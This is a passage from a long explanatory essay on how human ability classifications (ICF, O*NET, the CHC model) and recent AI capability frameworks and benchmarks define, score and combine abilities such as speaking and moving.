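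WHO's example of a man who walks with a cane on steep, slippery pavements shows the lack of anchors. WHO calls his difficulty moderate but codes it 3, which means severe. This is probably a slip, but no example task marks either level, so a reader can't tell which one WHO meant.

The codes also overlap. A chat with a friend about the weather involves starting, sustaining and ending a conversation, and WHO has a further code for conversing with one person. A machine that never lets its partner finish could lose marks under several of these codes for one fault. However, WHO tells coders not to infer one rating from another, which is good advice for testing machines too. If a woman has a limited capacity to move around, for example, the coder must check separately whether this causes her any problems in daily life.

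### Fleishman's abilities and O*NET

A list of abilities that goes back to the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman gives example tasks for each level. Fleishman wanted to describe what jobs demand of people. According to *Fleishman's Taxonomy of Human Abilities* (2017), a summary by IO Solutions, a company that sells tests to employers, he collected the abilities that earlier researchers had identified, refined them to make them more useful for describing tasks, and merged them into one list. The US Department of Labor uses 52 abilities based on his work in O*NET, its database of more than 900 occupations.

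O*NET classes 21 of the 52 abilities as cognitive, 10 as psychomotor (controlling and handling objects), 9 as physical and 12 as sensory. Speaking falls mainly under two abilities. Oral expression, a cognitive ability, is communicating information and ideas in speech so that others will understand. Speech clarity, which O*NET rather oddly classes as sensory, is speaking clearly so that others can understand.

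The two definitions sound alike, but the example tasks separate them. O*NET anchors its scale for oral expression at three points:

- Level 2: placing an order at a drive-through restaurant.
- Level 4: giving instructions to a lost motorist.
- Level 6: explaining advanced genetics to first-year college students.

For speech clarity, the lowest anchor is calling the numbers in a bingo game, which takes a clear voice but no ideas. System A could call the numbers but could not help the motorist, while System B could help the motorist, given some patience, but would call the numbers poorly. None of the 52 abilities covers taking turns, so a tester who used only this list would miss the fault that makes System A so bad at conversation.

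The anchors also rely on the assumption that anyone who can do the harder task can do the easier ones. This is reasonable for people, since a lecturer in genetics can nearly always order a burger. But a machine might deliver the lecture perfectly and then get confused when a customer at the drive-through says "No, wait, make that two". A tester who started at level 6 and assumed the machine could do the lower levels would overrate it. She has to test machines at every level, and may have to replace the single number that works for people with a list of passes and failures.

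Fleishman's list spreads moving over 19 psychomotor and physical abilities, and walking is not one of them. ICF codes describe activities, whereas Fleishman's list describes the abilities people use to carry them out. Crossing an icy car park requires gross body equilibrium, the ability to stay upright when unstable, and coordination of the arms, legs and torso. Buttoning a shirt requires finger dexterity. This explains how a person can do one and not the other. But the tester has to know which abilities a task requires, and these may be different for a machine. For example, a robot on four wide wheels hardly needs to balance to cross the car park.

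Many of the definitions in O*NET's *Browse by Abilities* refer to parts of the body. Finger dexterity means making precise movements with the fingers, trunk strength requires abdominal and lower back muscles, and stamina means exerting oneself without getting winded. The anchors are often more useful for testing machines than the definitions. The lowest anchor for finger dexterity is putting coins in a parking meter, which a robot with a gripper might do well, so a tester could keep the task and drop the requirement to use fingers. The highest anchor for trunk strength is 100 sit-ups, which has no obvious equivalent for a robot without a waist.

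A less visible problem is that the ratings in the database describe jobs, not people. Eight trained analysts rate how important each ability is to an occupation and what level it requires. Without testing any fundraising managers, the analysts in O*NET's latest round gave that job an average required level of 4.25 for oral expression, slightly above the level for helping the motorist.

_O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities_ (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025) reports very close agreement among the analysts, with a median reliability of 0.98 across 78 occupations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The analysts could consult earlier average ratings for all but the 20 new occupations, so their judgments were not fully independent. Even perfect agreement about what a job requires would not show that a machine at level 4.25 could do it, because the analysts had human workers in mind and had no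 reason to rate abilities that every applicant would have.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Many of the abilities in such lists come from patterns in test scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is a popular list of this kind, and AI researchers have based some of their tests on it.

In an invented example of the method, a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, imagining a sheet of paper being folded, and imagining a block being rotated. The researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if neither helps to predict the other. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, as do the two spatial tests. Each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3.

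People who do well on one test therefore tend to do well on all of them, but the link is stronger within each pair. The researcher can explain this by treating a score as a sum of three parts:

score = √0.3 × *G* + √0.4 × *B* + √0.3 × *S*

*G* is a general ability that affects all four tests. *B* is a broad ability, either verbal or spatial, that affects two of them. *S* is whatever is specific to one test, including luck. The parts are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Two tests that share both *G* and *B* then correlate at 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and two that share only *G* correlate at 0.3, as in the data. The researcher infers *G* and *B*, which nobody has observed directly, because they would account for the correlations. This procedure is called factor analysis.

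With many more tests, smaller clusters, called narrow abilities, appear inside the broad ones. Kyllonen describes how Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of such data in 1993 and arrived at three layers: a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and between 4 and 14 narrow abilities under each of those. For example, the broad ability of fluid intelligence, or reasoning, includes the narrow abilities of induction and quantitative reasoning. Carroll relied partly on his own judgment to decide which factors from different studies were the same. The CHC model combines his results with those of Cattell and Horn.

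This list has an advantage over the other two because people have taken tests for every entry, but the tests cover only a small part of speaking. Crystallised intelligence, the knowledge people acquire from their culture, overlaps heavily with verbal ability, though Kyllonen's best examples of tests for it are vocabulary, reading comprehension and filling in missing words. Someone who had never spoken aloud could pass all of these tests, and System A could read aloud beautifully without passing any. Hearing is a separate broad ability, which includes telling speech sounds apart. Kyllonen suggests adding collaboration and communication as a further ability because the main list doesn't cover them.

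Moving gets even less space. Carroll left out psychomotor ability, touch and the sense of one's own movement because he was studying cognition. Later versions of the CHC model include them. Kyllonen's examples of psychomotor tests are coordinating several limbs and following a moving target, and he considers psychomotor ability less central to judging what machines could do at work. A tester looking for tasks involving stairs, doors or buttons would have to go back to the ICF.

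Movement is missing partly because of which tests were included. Kyllonen quotes the psychologist Wendy Johnson, who helped develop a rival model, as saying that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". The earliest tests were mostly samples of schoolwork, with some tasks from psychology laboratories.

More tests of movement would not fully solve this. Suppose the researcher adds "cross the room without falling over" to her four tests, and all thousand people succeed. Their scores on the new test don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on the other tests, and the analysis will not find an ability to cross a room. The method finds abilities through differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that every healthy adult has in full, even though a robot may lack it.

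Researchers disagree about how to divide even human abilities. Kyllonen reports complaints that the CHC model contains too many abilities with too little evidence for each, and that it wrongly combines recalling facts with producing new ideas. The general factor accounts for 30 to 70 per cent of the differences between people on any test, so scores for the broad abilities can be less independent than they look.

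Judged by the six conditions, the three classifications have different gaps.

| Condition | ICF | O*NET abilities | CHC model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names tasks | Gives examples, but no set tasks | Yes, in the anchors | Yes, in the tests |
| Gives the range of situations | Well for walking, poorly for speaking | No | No |
| Has anchored levels | No | Yes, but written for rating jobs | Only by comparison with other people's scores |
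| Allows separate scores | Mostly, with some overlap | Mostly | Partly, because of the general factor |
| Avoids needless anatomy | Not for walking | Often not | Mostly |
| Covers speaking and moving | Best of the three | Omits taking turns | Very little of moving |

A tester could take the activities from the ICF, write anchors in the style of Fleishman's list, and use tests from the CHC model where they exist. This combination would fill many of the gaps in the table, but it would not remove the assumptions about the person being tested.

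### What the three classifications take for granted

All three lists describe people, so their makers could leave out many abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, the lowest anchor for stamina in O*NET is walking a quarter of a mile. A person who can do that can also stop, turn round and avoid obstacles, so nobody tests for these abilities. A robot might cover the same distance without being able to stop or avoid an obstacle.

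WHO also assumes that the person being assessed has a health condition, and compares her with people who do not have it. This gives "severe difficulty" a fairly clear meaning for someone recovering from a stroke. But a robot has no health condition, so the tester has to choose the comparison group. A wheeled warehouse robot has complete difficulty with walking when compared with healthy adults, and none when compared with other warehouse robots. The ICF offers no guidance on this choice because therapists have never needed any.

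The lists are also based on the assumption that the person being assessed had an upbringing. WHO mentions upbringing and education among the personal factors that can affect functioning, but does not classify these factors. Vocabulary test scores depend heavily on both upbringing and education. People learn words by living among speakers, and Kyllonen mentions the theory that they use reasoning to do it, which would explain why people with large vocabularies tend to reason well. A language model has learned its words from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may also reason well, but its vocabulary score is weaker evidence of this than a person's would be.

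Memory tests have a similar weakness. People find it harder to repeat a string of digits backwards than forwards because they have to rearrange the digits while holding them in mind. Psychologists therefore use backward repetition as a sign of working memory, which is closely related to reasoning. A one-line program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. Its perfect score shows that it can reverse digits, but treating that score as a measure of working memory assumes that the program does the task the way a person does.

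The mistakes can also make a machine look less capable than it is. A crane can lift a piano but would fail a test of trunk strength because it has no abdominal muscles. A tester can correct this by rewriting the entry around the result, as with the coins and the parking meter. Omissions from the lists are harder to correct. Before she asks a machine to give directions to a lost motorist, the tester ought to check that it would notice if he drove off partway through. She may not think to check this, because she would never think to check it with a person.

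## Lists of cognitive abilities made for testing AI

Since 2025, several groups of AI researchers have published lists of abilities designed to test AI, though they took most of the headings from research on people. Three of the lists include a scoring method, and a score means something different on each.

### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for this, they adapted the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model into ten domains and gave each 10 per cent of the total score. A machine that reaches 100 per cent counts as an AGI.

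Each domain contains narrower abilities with sample tasks. One question about commonsense knowledge, for example, is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a machine by hand, adding the best tests available at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, developers can't simply train a model on the answers, but two testers may pick different questions and arrive at different total scores.

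Hendrycks and colleagues chose tasks that test abilities well-educated adults often have, and did not require the combined knowledge of all such adults, which no individual has. A score of 57 per cent therefore means that a machine can do somewhat more than half of what is on the list, not that it beat 57 per cent of adults.

They gave scores for two OpenAI models, with a maximum of 10 points in each domain.

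| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These totals are out of date because OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6 Astra and later models, but the pattern is still useful. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. One ability in that domain is to keep following a user's corrections over time without being reminded. A written list has an advantage over a live judge here, because a judge who chats with a stranger for five minutes could not discover this weakness.

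Speaking comes under auditory processing, in an entry called "voice" that has two parts. Natural speech means uttering sentences that don't sound robotic, and natural conversation means keeping up an exchange without long delays or excessive interruptions. System A, the fluent reader, would pass the first part but fail the second, on which System B would do much better. The entry also covers taking turns, which O*NET's list omits. Other abilities a speaker needs are in other domains. Thinking of several ways to phrase an idea counts as retrieving memories, and working out what a listener believes counts as reasoning.

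Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's sensors and actuators (the parts that make it move). The remark by Harnad's student about paralysis supports this choice.

But the mind and the actuators are hard to separate. A robot that crushes an egg may have a clumsy gripper, or it may have misjudged how hard to squeeze, which a better gripper would not fix. The list also keeps one test of movement, "pointer fluency", which is the speed and accuracy of moving something like a virtual mouse. A virtual mouse has no weight and never slips, so hardware has little effect on the result. Still, if hitting a small button on a screen is evidence about the mind, there needs to be a reason why hitting a light switch is not.

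### Ten faculties and a sample of adults

The Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell and colleagues also has ten headings, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

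Burnell and colleagues drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so they could include abilities that nearly everyone has, such as telling light from dark. Factor analysis of test scores would miss these abilities.

The amount of detail varies widely. Visual perception has 13 sub-abilities. Six concern surface features such as colour, depth and motion, and seven involve meaning, such as counting objects or following the events in a video. Speech generation has five: clarity, grammar, choice of words, prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech) and emotional expression. Motor control has one line, which defines it as controlling a body or robotic actuators. That definition covers both sprinting across a car park and buttoning a shirt, so it is no more specific than the word "moving".

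Burnell and colleagues' framework separates carrying out an action from deciding which action to attempt, a distinction that would help in testing movement. A robot that correctly decides to turn a coat the right way round before fastening it, but then fumbles every button, would earn credit for planning and lose marks for motor control. The distinction is harder to apply to speech, because the framework counts choosing the right word as part of generation.

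None of the five speech sub-abilities involves another speaker. Responding appropriately to other people falls under social cognition, so a test of conversation needs tasks from at least two faculties.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing in three stages.

1. The system attempts a broad suite of tasks covering every faculty. Some tasks isolate a single faculty, and an independent organisation audits both the tasks and the results.
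2. A large, representative sample of educated adults attempts the same tasks.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Percentages of this kind work badly for abilities that everybody has. Suppose a thousand adults all name the colour of a traffic light correctly. A machine that names it correctly and a machine that gets it wrong would both score zero, because neither outperforms any of the adults. Combining many tasks into one score per faculty reduces the problem, but a machine could then make up for misreading traffic lights by excelling at reading comprehension.

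Burnell and colleagues say they did not set out to write the definitive account of cognition. They think some parts of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and they note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They drew profiles of three hypothetical systems but did not score any real ones. They also reported large gaps in the existing tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

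### The Kaggle competition

To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced it in March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes, and gave entrants a month to design tests and try them on leading models. The competition had tracks for the four neglected faculties and executive functions, but none for speech or movement.

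*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, explains the thinking behind Turn Bench, a set of simple games that won a prize in the executive functions track. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the plan. In one game, a Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

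The battle games resemble Pokémon, with hidden rules about which creature is strong against which. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures. By about turn 13, when it was ready to commit, the rules had reversed.

Five people tried the games and found them easy. This suggests that the models did not fail because the puzzles were impossible, but five people are far from a representative sample of adults. The scores are also hard to interpret. zxsimon attributes the Qwen model's defeat to both poor working memory and inflexibility, and a tester who saw only the result could not tell these causes apart.

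zxsimon has doubts about the test as well. A score depends partly on how well the instructions bring out a model's ability, and a good result in a small game may not carry over to real work. A good test, on this view, should either closely match the intended use or give stable results across many ways of presenting the task. zxsimon concedes that Turn Bench does neither.

### Rating what each question demands

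*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ADeLe, which first rates how much of each ability a question demands and then finds how demanding a question has to be before a model fails.

Of the 18 scales, eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for features that make a question harder without requiring more thought, namely how unusual it is and how long it takes. A rater gives each question a level from 0 to 5+ on every scale, guided by three examples per level. Each question also gets a number for how hard its answer is to guess.

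The preprint of the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) contains the scales in full. One example is a four-option question about who wrote the Queensberry rules for boxing, published in 1867. John Graham Chambers wrote them, though the Marquess of Queensberry is the tempting answer. A rater would treat the question as follows.

- Attention and scan: level 2, because the right name stands among a few distractors.
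- Verbal expression: level 1, the usual level for multiple-choice questions, because the candidate only has to pick an option.
- Knowledge of social sciences and humanities: a level on a scale that runs roughly from elementary school to graduate study.
- Difficulty of guessing: 75, because a blind guess will be wrong three times out of four.

A second version opens with an unnecessary sentence about the rules and offers eight names to choose from. Its attention level rises to 3 and its difficulty of guessing to 87.5, but it requires no more knowledge of boxing history than the first. If a model answers the first version correctly and fails the second, a tester has a good idea why, which they could not get from a percentage score alone.

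OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five members of the team together rated 900 pairs, each made up of a question and a scale, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Fifteen language models, all from early 2025 or before, then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has an even chance of answering correctly. Zhou and colleagues estimate it after leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If a tester repeated the hardest questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3.

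This solves part of the weighting problem with Systems A and B, where changing the mix of tasks changed which system passed. The proportion of easy and hard questions no longer matters on any one scale, but a tester who wants a single verdict still has to decide how much each scale counts.

The scales also make the word "reasoning" more precise. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. Both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues put the model's quantitative reasoning at 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while the olympiad problems require around 4 and sometimes 5 on several scales. Reporting the level of reasoning the model can manage is therefore more useful than reporting whether it can reason.

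### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict, from a question's 19 numbers, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The predictions are scored by the probability that the program gave a randomly chosen question the model got right a better chance of success than a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.

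The program's average score across the models, with more weight on the stronger ones, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A much larger language model trained to make predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, but fell much further behind on new benchmarks.

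Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This probably misdescribes the 0.88 in the published results, which is GPT-4o's score for familiar tasks on the measure above. Its score for new tasks was 0.85. Neither score is the percentage of predictions that were correct.

### Levels and people

The levels are also meant to indicate what share of people can solve a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) should be able to solve a question at level *l*, which means one in ten at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues derived this rule from figures on how many people reach each stage of education, then extended it to the other scales and left proper calibration for later.

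The rule does not fit some of Zhou and colleagues' own examples. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the listener has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which implies that only one person in a thousand would get it right, but most five-year-olds do. Finding all the vowels in a short sentence is level 2 for attention, which implies that nine people out of ten would fail. The levels put questions in a useful order of difficulty, as the predictions show, but a tester can't yet use them to set a human standard.

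### Speaking and moving on the demand scales

The scale closest to speaking is verbal expression, which grades composition. Saying "I need water" is level 1, writing short clinical notes is level 3, and writing a detailed legal brief is level 4. Copying text from one format to another is level 0. Reading aloud is this kind of copying, so System A would get no credit for its only talent, and System B would not lose points for its poor pronunciation.

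Conversation hardly appears in the questions either. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones to make marking reliable. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it rules out most conversation because almost every remark has several valid replies.

The team made no scale for movement because it studied only language models. The scale for verbal comprehension lists some physical tasks, such as twisting the lid off a container and using a stick to push a banana through a fence, as examples of tasks that require no comprehension. Microsoft says the method can be extended to robots, but someone would have to write new scales for them.

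### A layered list for sorting research

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) give a more recent list in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, arranging 14 domains and 91 narrower skills in three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory; the middle contains language, reasoning, emotion and the understanding of other minds; and the top contains abilities such as planning and moral reasoning. The researchers placed each domain according to how early it develops in children and which other abilities it relies on.

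The layers can help a tester find the cause of a failure. For example, if a model rates an accidental injury as harshly as a deliberate one, the tester can check whether it correctly identified what the person intended, an ability in the layer below moral reasoning. Fang and colleagues derived these connections from research on people and did not test whether they hold in language models.

The list was used to sort research papers, not to score machines, so it has no human baseline. Three AI models labelled the papers, and a fourth settled the harder disagreements. Of 15,934 papers on language models, 22.3 per cent directly studied the meaning of language and 21.3 per cent studied reasoning. Six domains, including emotion and creativity, each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of the papers.

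Even a detailed list of abilities can be used without keeping its finer distinctions. Among papers on attention, 99.3 per cent dealt with selecting relevant information, but only 21.9 per cent dealt with staying attentive over time. In a summary of this research, "attention" can therefore usually be read as "selective attention".

Fang and colleagues separate the literal meaning of language from its use in context, which includes hints, politeness and figures of speech. A conversation partner needs both, but only 3.5 per cent of the papers directly studied use in context. Fang and colleagues excluded fine motor control because they saw no meaningful counterpart to it in a language model's behaviour.

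### Whether questions measure the ability they are filed under

A tester who adopts one of these lists still needs questions for each ability, and will often take them from existing benchmarks. Bean and colleagues' review found that benchmarks often come without evidence that they measure what they are meant to. Fang and colleagues cite another of its findings, that reasoning made up 18.5 per cent of what the benchmarks were meant to measure. Someone looking for a test of reasoning therefore has many benchmarks to choose from but little evidence about which ones measure it.

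Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check whether 20 benchmarks measure the abilities their makers say they do. A benchmark's questions should cover a wide range of levels on those abilities, with an average of at least 2, and should average below 2 on all other scales. No benchmark met both conditions, and only five had the required range on even one of the abilities their makers named.

MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions had the required range only on the attention scale. A model may therefore fail because it overlooked a number in a long patient record, and the tester will conclude that it can't do the calculation. A benchmark based on civil service examinations is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions varied enough only in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they demanded.

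This verdict is harsh partly because of the conditions. A benchmark whose questions are all at level 3 for logic fails the first condition but may still be a good test of whether a model can reason at that level. The ratings also come from the same team's scales, so the check is only as good as those scales.

Good predictions are some evidence for the scales, because ratings unrelated to difficulty would not predict success. They are weaker evidence that each scale measures what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set, so several of the others could be misnamed without much effect on the predictions.

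The other two lists also have problems with how they sort abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues put natural speech under auditory processing, so a program that reads text aloud could score points there without being able to hear. Burnell and colleagues list grammar and word choice under both text and speech. In a voice system that chains three programs, the text model chooses the words, so a single weakness in that model would lower both scores.

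Burnell and colleagues also discuss how access to tools can change what a question measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but it tests searching if the system can use the internet. Giving people the same tools, as they recommend, makes the comparison fair, but a question classified as a memory test then measures how well both people and the system search.

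### Where the coarse words remain

The three scored lists divide the work of specifying a capacity very differently.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Natural speech and natural conversation | Five qualities of speech | Composing text |
| Moving | Moving a pointer | One line | Nothing |
| Comparison | A well-educated adult, by description | A representative sample of adults | A rule of thumb about how many people could answer |
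| Score | Share of the listed abilities | Percentage of people outperformed | Level of difficulty reached |
| Real systems scored | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None | 15 language models |

The lists define knowledge, memory and reasoning precisely enough to meet much of the objection that such capacities are too coarse. Another tester can check and perhaps refute the claim that "GPT-5 stores no new long-term memories" or that "this model handles quantitative questions up to about level 4", but not the claim that "GPT-5 thinks like a person".

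Speaking is now better defined, because Systems A and B get different marks for different things. But the new entries also use imprecise terms. A tester has to decide how many interruptions are "excessive" and how long a "long delay" is, which depends on what the speaker has asked the machine to do. The test also needs judges to decide what counts as "natural" or as "emotional expression", and the choice of judges can change the result, as it did in the chat experiments.

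The lists include almost nothing about moving, which their makers can reasonably defend because they set out to measure cognition. A tester who wants to know whether a robot moves as well as a person still has only the everyday word and the older lists written for patients and workers. Demand scales might suit movement well. They could show, for instance, that a robot with good enough grip and balance fails to dress a squirming child because it can't anticipate the child's movements. Someone would first have to decide that anticipation, grip and balance are the right scales. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs by adapting an earlier list and discussing over several rounds which abilities to divide further.

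## Whether passing every part amounts to having the capacity

A machine that passes every test on a complete, well-chosen list for speaking and moving may still be unable to speak and move as people do, because people rarely use these abilities one at a time. A woman walking to the station with a friend, for example, listens, replies, steps round a puddle and breaks off mid-sentence to check for cars.

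### Parts and their organisation

Psychologists often explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and showing that exercising these in an organised way amounts to exercising the original. Cummins calls this functional analysis and compares it to an assembly line, where each worker has a simple task but the product comes out right only if the workers follow a certain order. Multiplying 27 by 32 breaks down into small sums such as 2 × 7 and 5 + 1. A child who gets every small sum right but writes the results in the wrong columns will still get the wrong answer.

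Cummins adds that the simpler the parts are compared with the whole, the more sophisticated their organisation has to be. A list that divides a capacity into simpler parts can therefore leave more of it untested. A machine could pass separate tests of hearing, choosing and pronouncing a word and still be unable to hold a conversation. Testing whether it can hold a conversation also tests how those parts are organised.

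Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, distinguishes two ways of dividing a capacity. One divides what a person can do into simpler things that the same person can do, so that baking a cake becomes measuring the ingredients and mixing them. The other divides the machinery inside the person into processes, which psychologists draw as boxes, with arrows showing which processes depend on the output of others. Lists of abilities divide capacities in the first way and usually don't show how the parts depend on each other. A cook could do everything on such a list, measuring, mixing and baking, and still not make a cake if they heated the flour in the oven before mixing in the eggs.

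### Talking while walking

To test whether older people can combine walking and talking, doctors ask them a question during a walk and note whether they stop to answer. *Transforming a Concept in a Tool* (Saccani, Contemori and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1997 study in which most of those who stopped fell within six months, while those who kept walking had a much lower risk. Everyone in the study could walk and could answer a question, so testing each ability separately would not have revealed the difference.

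Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, describes a stricter experiment on Alzheimer's disease. He and his colleagues asked patients, healthy people of the same age and young adults to follow a moving target and to repeat strings of digits. They first adjusted the target's speed and the strings' length until all three groups did equally well on each task alone. When people did both tasks at once, the two healthy groups hardly got worse, but the patients made many more mistakes. A later study found that patients' performance dropped in the same way even when the tasks were very easy, so overload does not explain the result. Baddeley concluded that coordinating two tasks is a separate capacity.

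Doing two tasks at once does not always require something beyond the ability to do each one alone. Foley, Kaschel and Della Sala (2013), in *Dual Task Performance in Parkinson's Disease*, found no dual-task deficit in 13 people with Parkinson's. Older people often seem worse than younger ones at doing two things at once, but *Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* cites a meta-analysis in which the difference shrank to about zero in studies that had first matched the groups on the single tasks. For many people, then, performance on the separate tasks predicts performance on both together fairly well.

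A tester can't assume that a machine able to speak and to act can do both together, because engineers have often built the two abilities separately. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*, describe earlier systems as able to converse or to act, but not both. They joined a speech model to an action model, then gave the combined model further training in speaking while acting. In one test, the robot is putting a black bowl in a drawer when someone asks where the bowl is. The bowl may be on the table, in the gripper or inside the drawer, depending on how far the robot has got. A machine could do well in separate tests of answering questions and moving bowls and still get this answer wrong.

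*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a humanoid robot that runs two copies of one model, coordinated by explicit rules in its software. One copy carries out the current task while the other listens. The listening copy answers questions without interrupting the work, but halts the other copy if somebody says "stop". With a different rule, the same two copies would make a robot that stops working whenever somebody speaks.

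The result also depends on which tasks are combined. *Dual-Task Performance in Older Adults With and Without Idiopathic Normal Pressure Hydrocephalus* compares older people who may have this condition, a build-up of fluid in the brain that affects walking, with others who probably don't. Ordinary conversation made 10 per cent of the first group stop walking, but nobody in the second. The groups no longer differed when the researchers replaced conversation with formal word-finding tasks, so a tester who used only those tasks would have missed the problem.

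A tester also shouldn't demand that talking have no effect on walking. *Task matters* reports that studies consistently find people walk more slowly when they do a second task, so a robot that slows down as much as people do has met the human standard. If a robot keeps talking while it crosses a busy road at full speed, it has, if anything, organised its abilities badly.

### What separate scores imply about the whole

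Suppose fetching a cup of tea takes ten steps and a robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the whole task 95 per cent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5 per cent of the time.

The steps may not be independent. If a single cause, such as poor light, makes all ten steps fail on the same errands, the robot completes 95 per cent of its errands. If no two failures fall on the same errand, it completes only 50 per cent. The ten scores are compatible with any rate in between. The way the steps are organised can also raise the completion rate. A robot that notices each failed step and tries once more, with the same chance of success, completes each step 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole errand about 97.5 per cent of the time.

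All these figures assume the robot does each step as well during the errand as it does alone. If the steps interfere with each other, the result can be worse than 50 per cent.

In the comparison of voice systems on hesitant speakers, one system completed 60 per cent of its tasks. *Voice Agents* (2026) reports that the same system took its turn 96 per cent of the time and scored 0.876 out of 1 for choosing the right software tools. Most people would expect a higher completion rate from those two scores alone. Either the system failed at a step that neither score covers, or its errors accumulated over tasks with several steps.

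Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten faculties form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1). Burnell and colleagues partly address this with their two composite faculties. They also want a separate measurement for each combination of senses, and insist that tests of faculties cannot replace trials of the whole system in the work it will do. Real work is a sensible guide to which combinations to test. People walk while talking every day, so that combination is more worth testing than one they rarely need, such as doing long division while identifying a smell.

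### Averages that hide a zero

A single total can also hide a missing part. A machine that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an average of 90, but its lowest score and its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) are both 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine with 90 per cent on their own total and nothing for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

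Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the plain average. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores. At *p* = 1, *M*ₚ is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores count for more. For two scores, 100 and 25, *M*ₚ is 62.5 at *p* = 1, 50 at *p* = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 40 at *p* = −1. Fourati averages *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

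| | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

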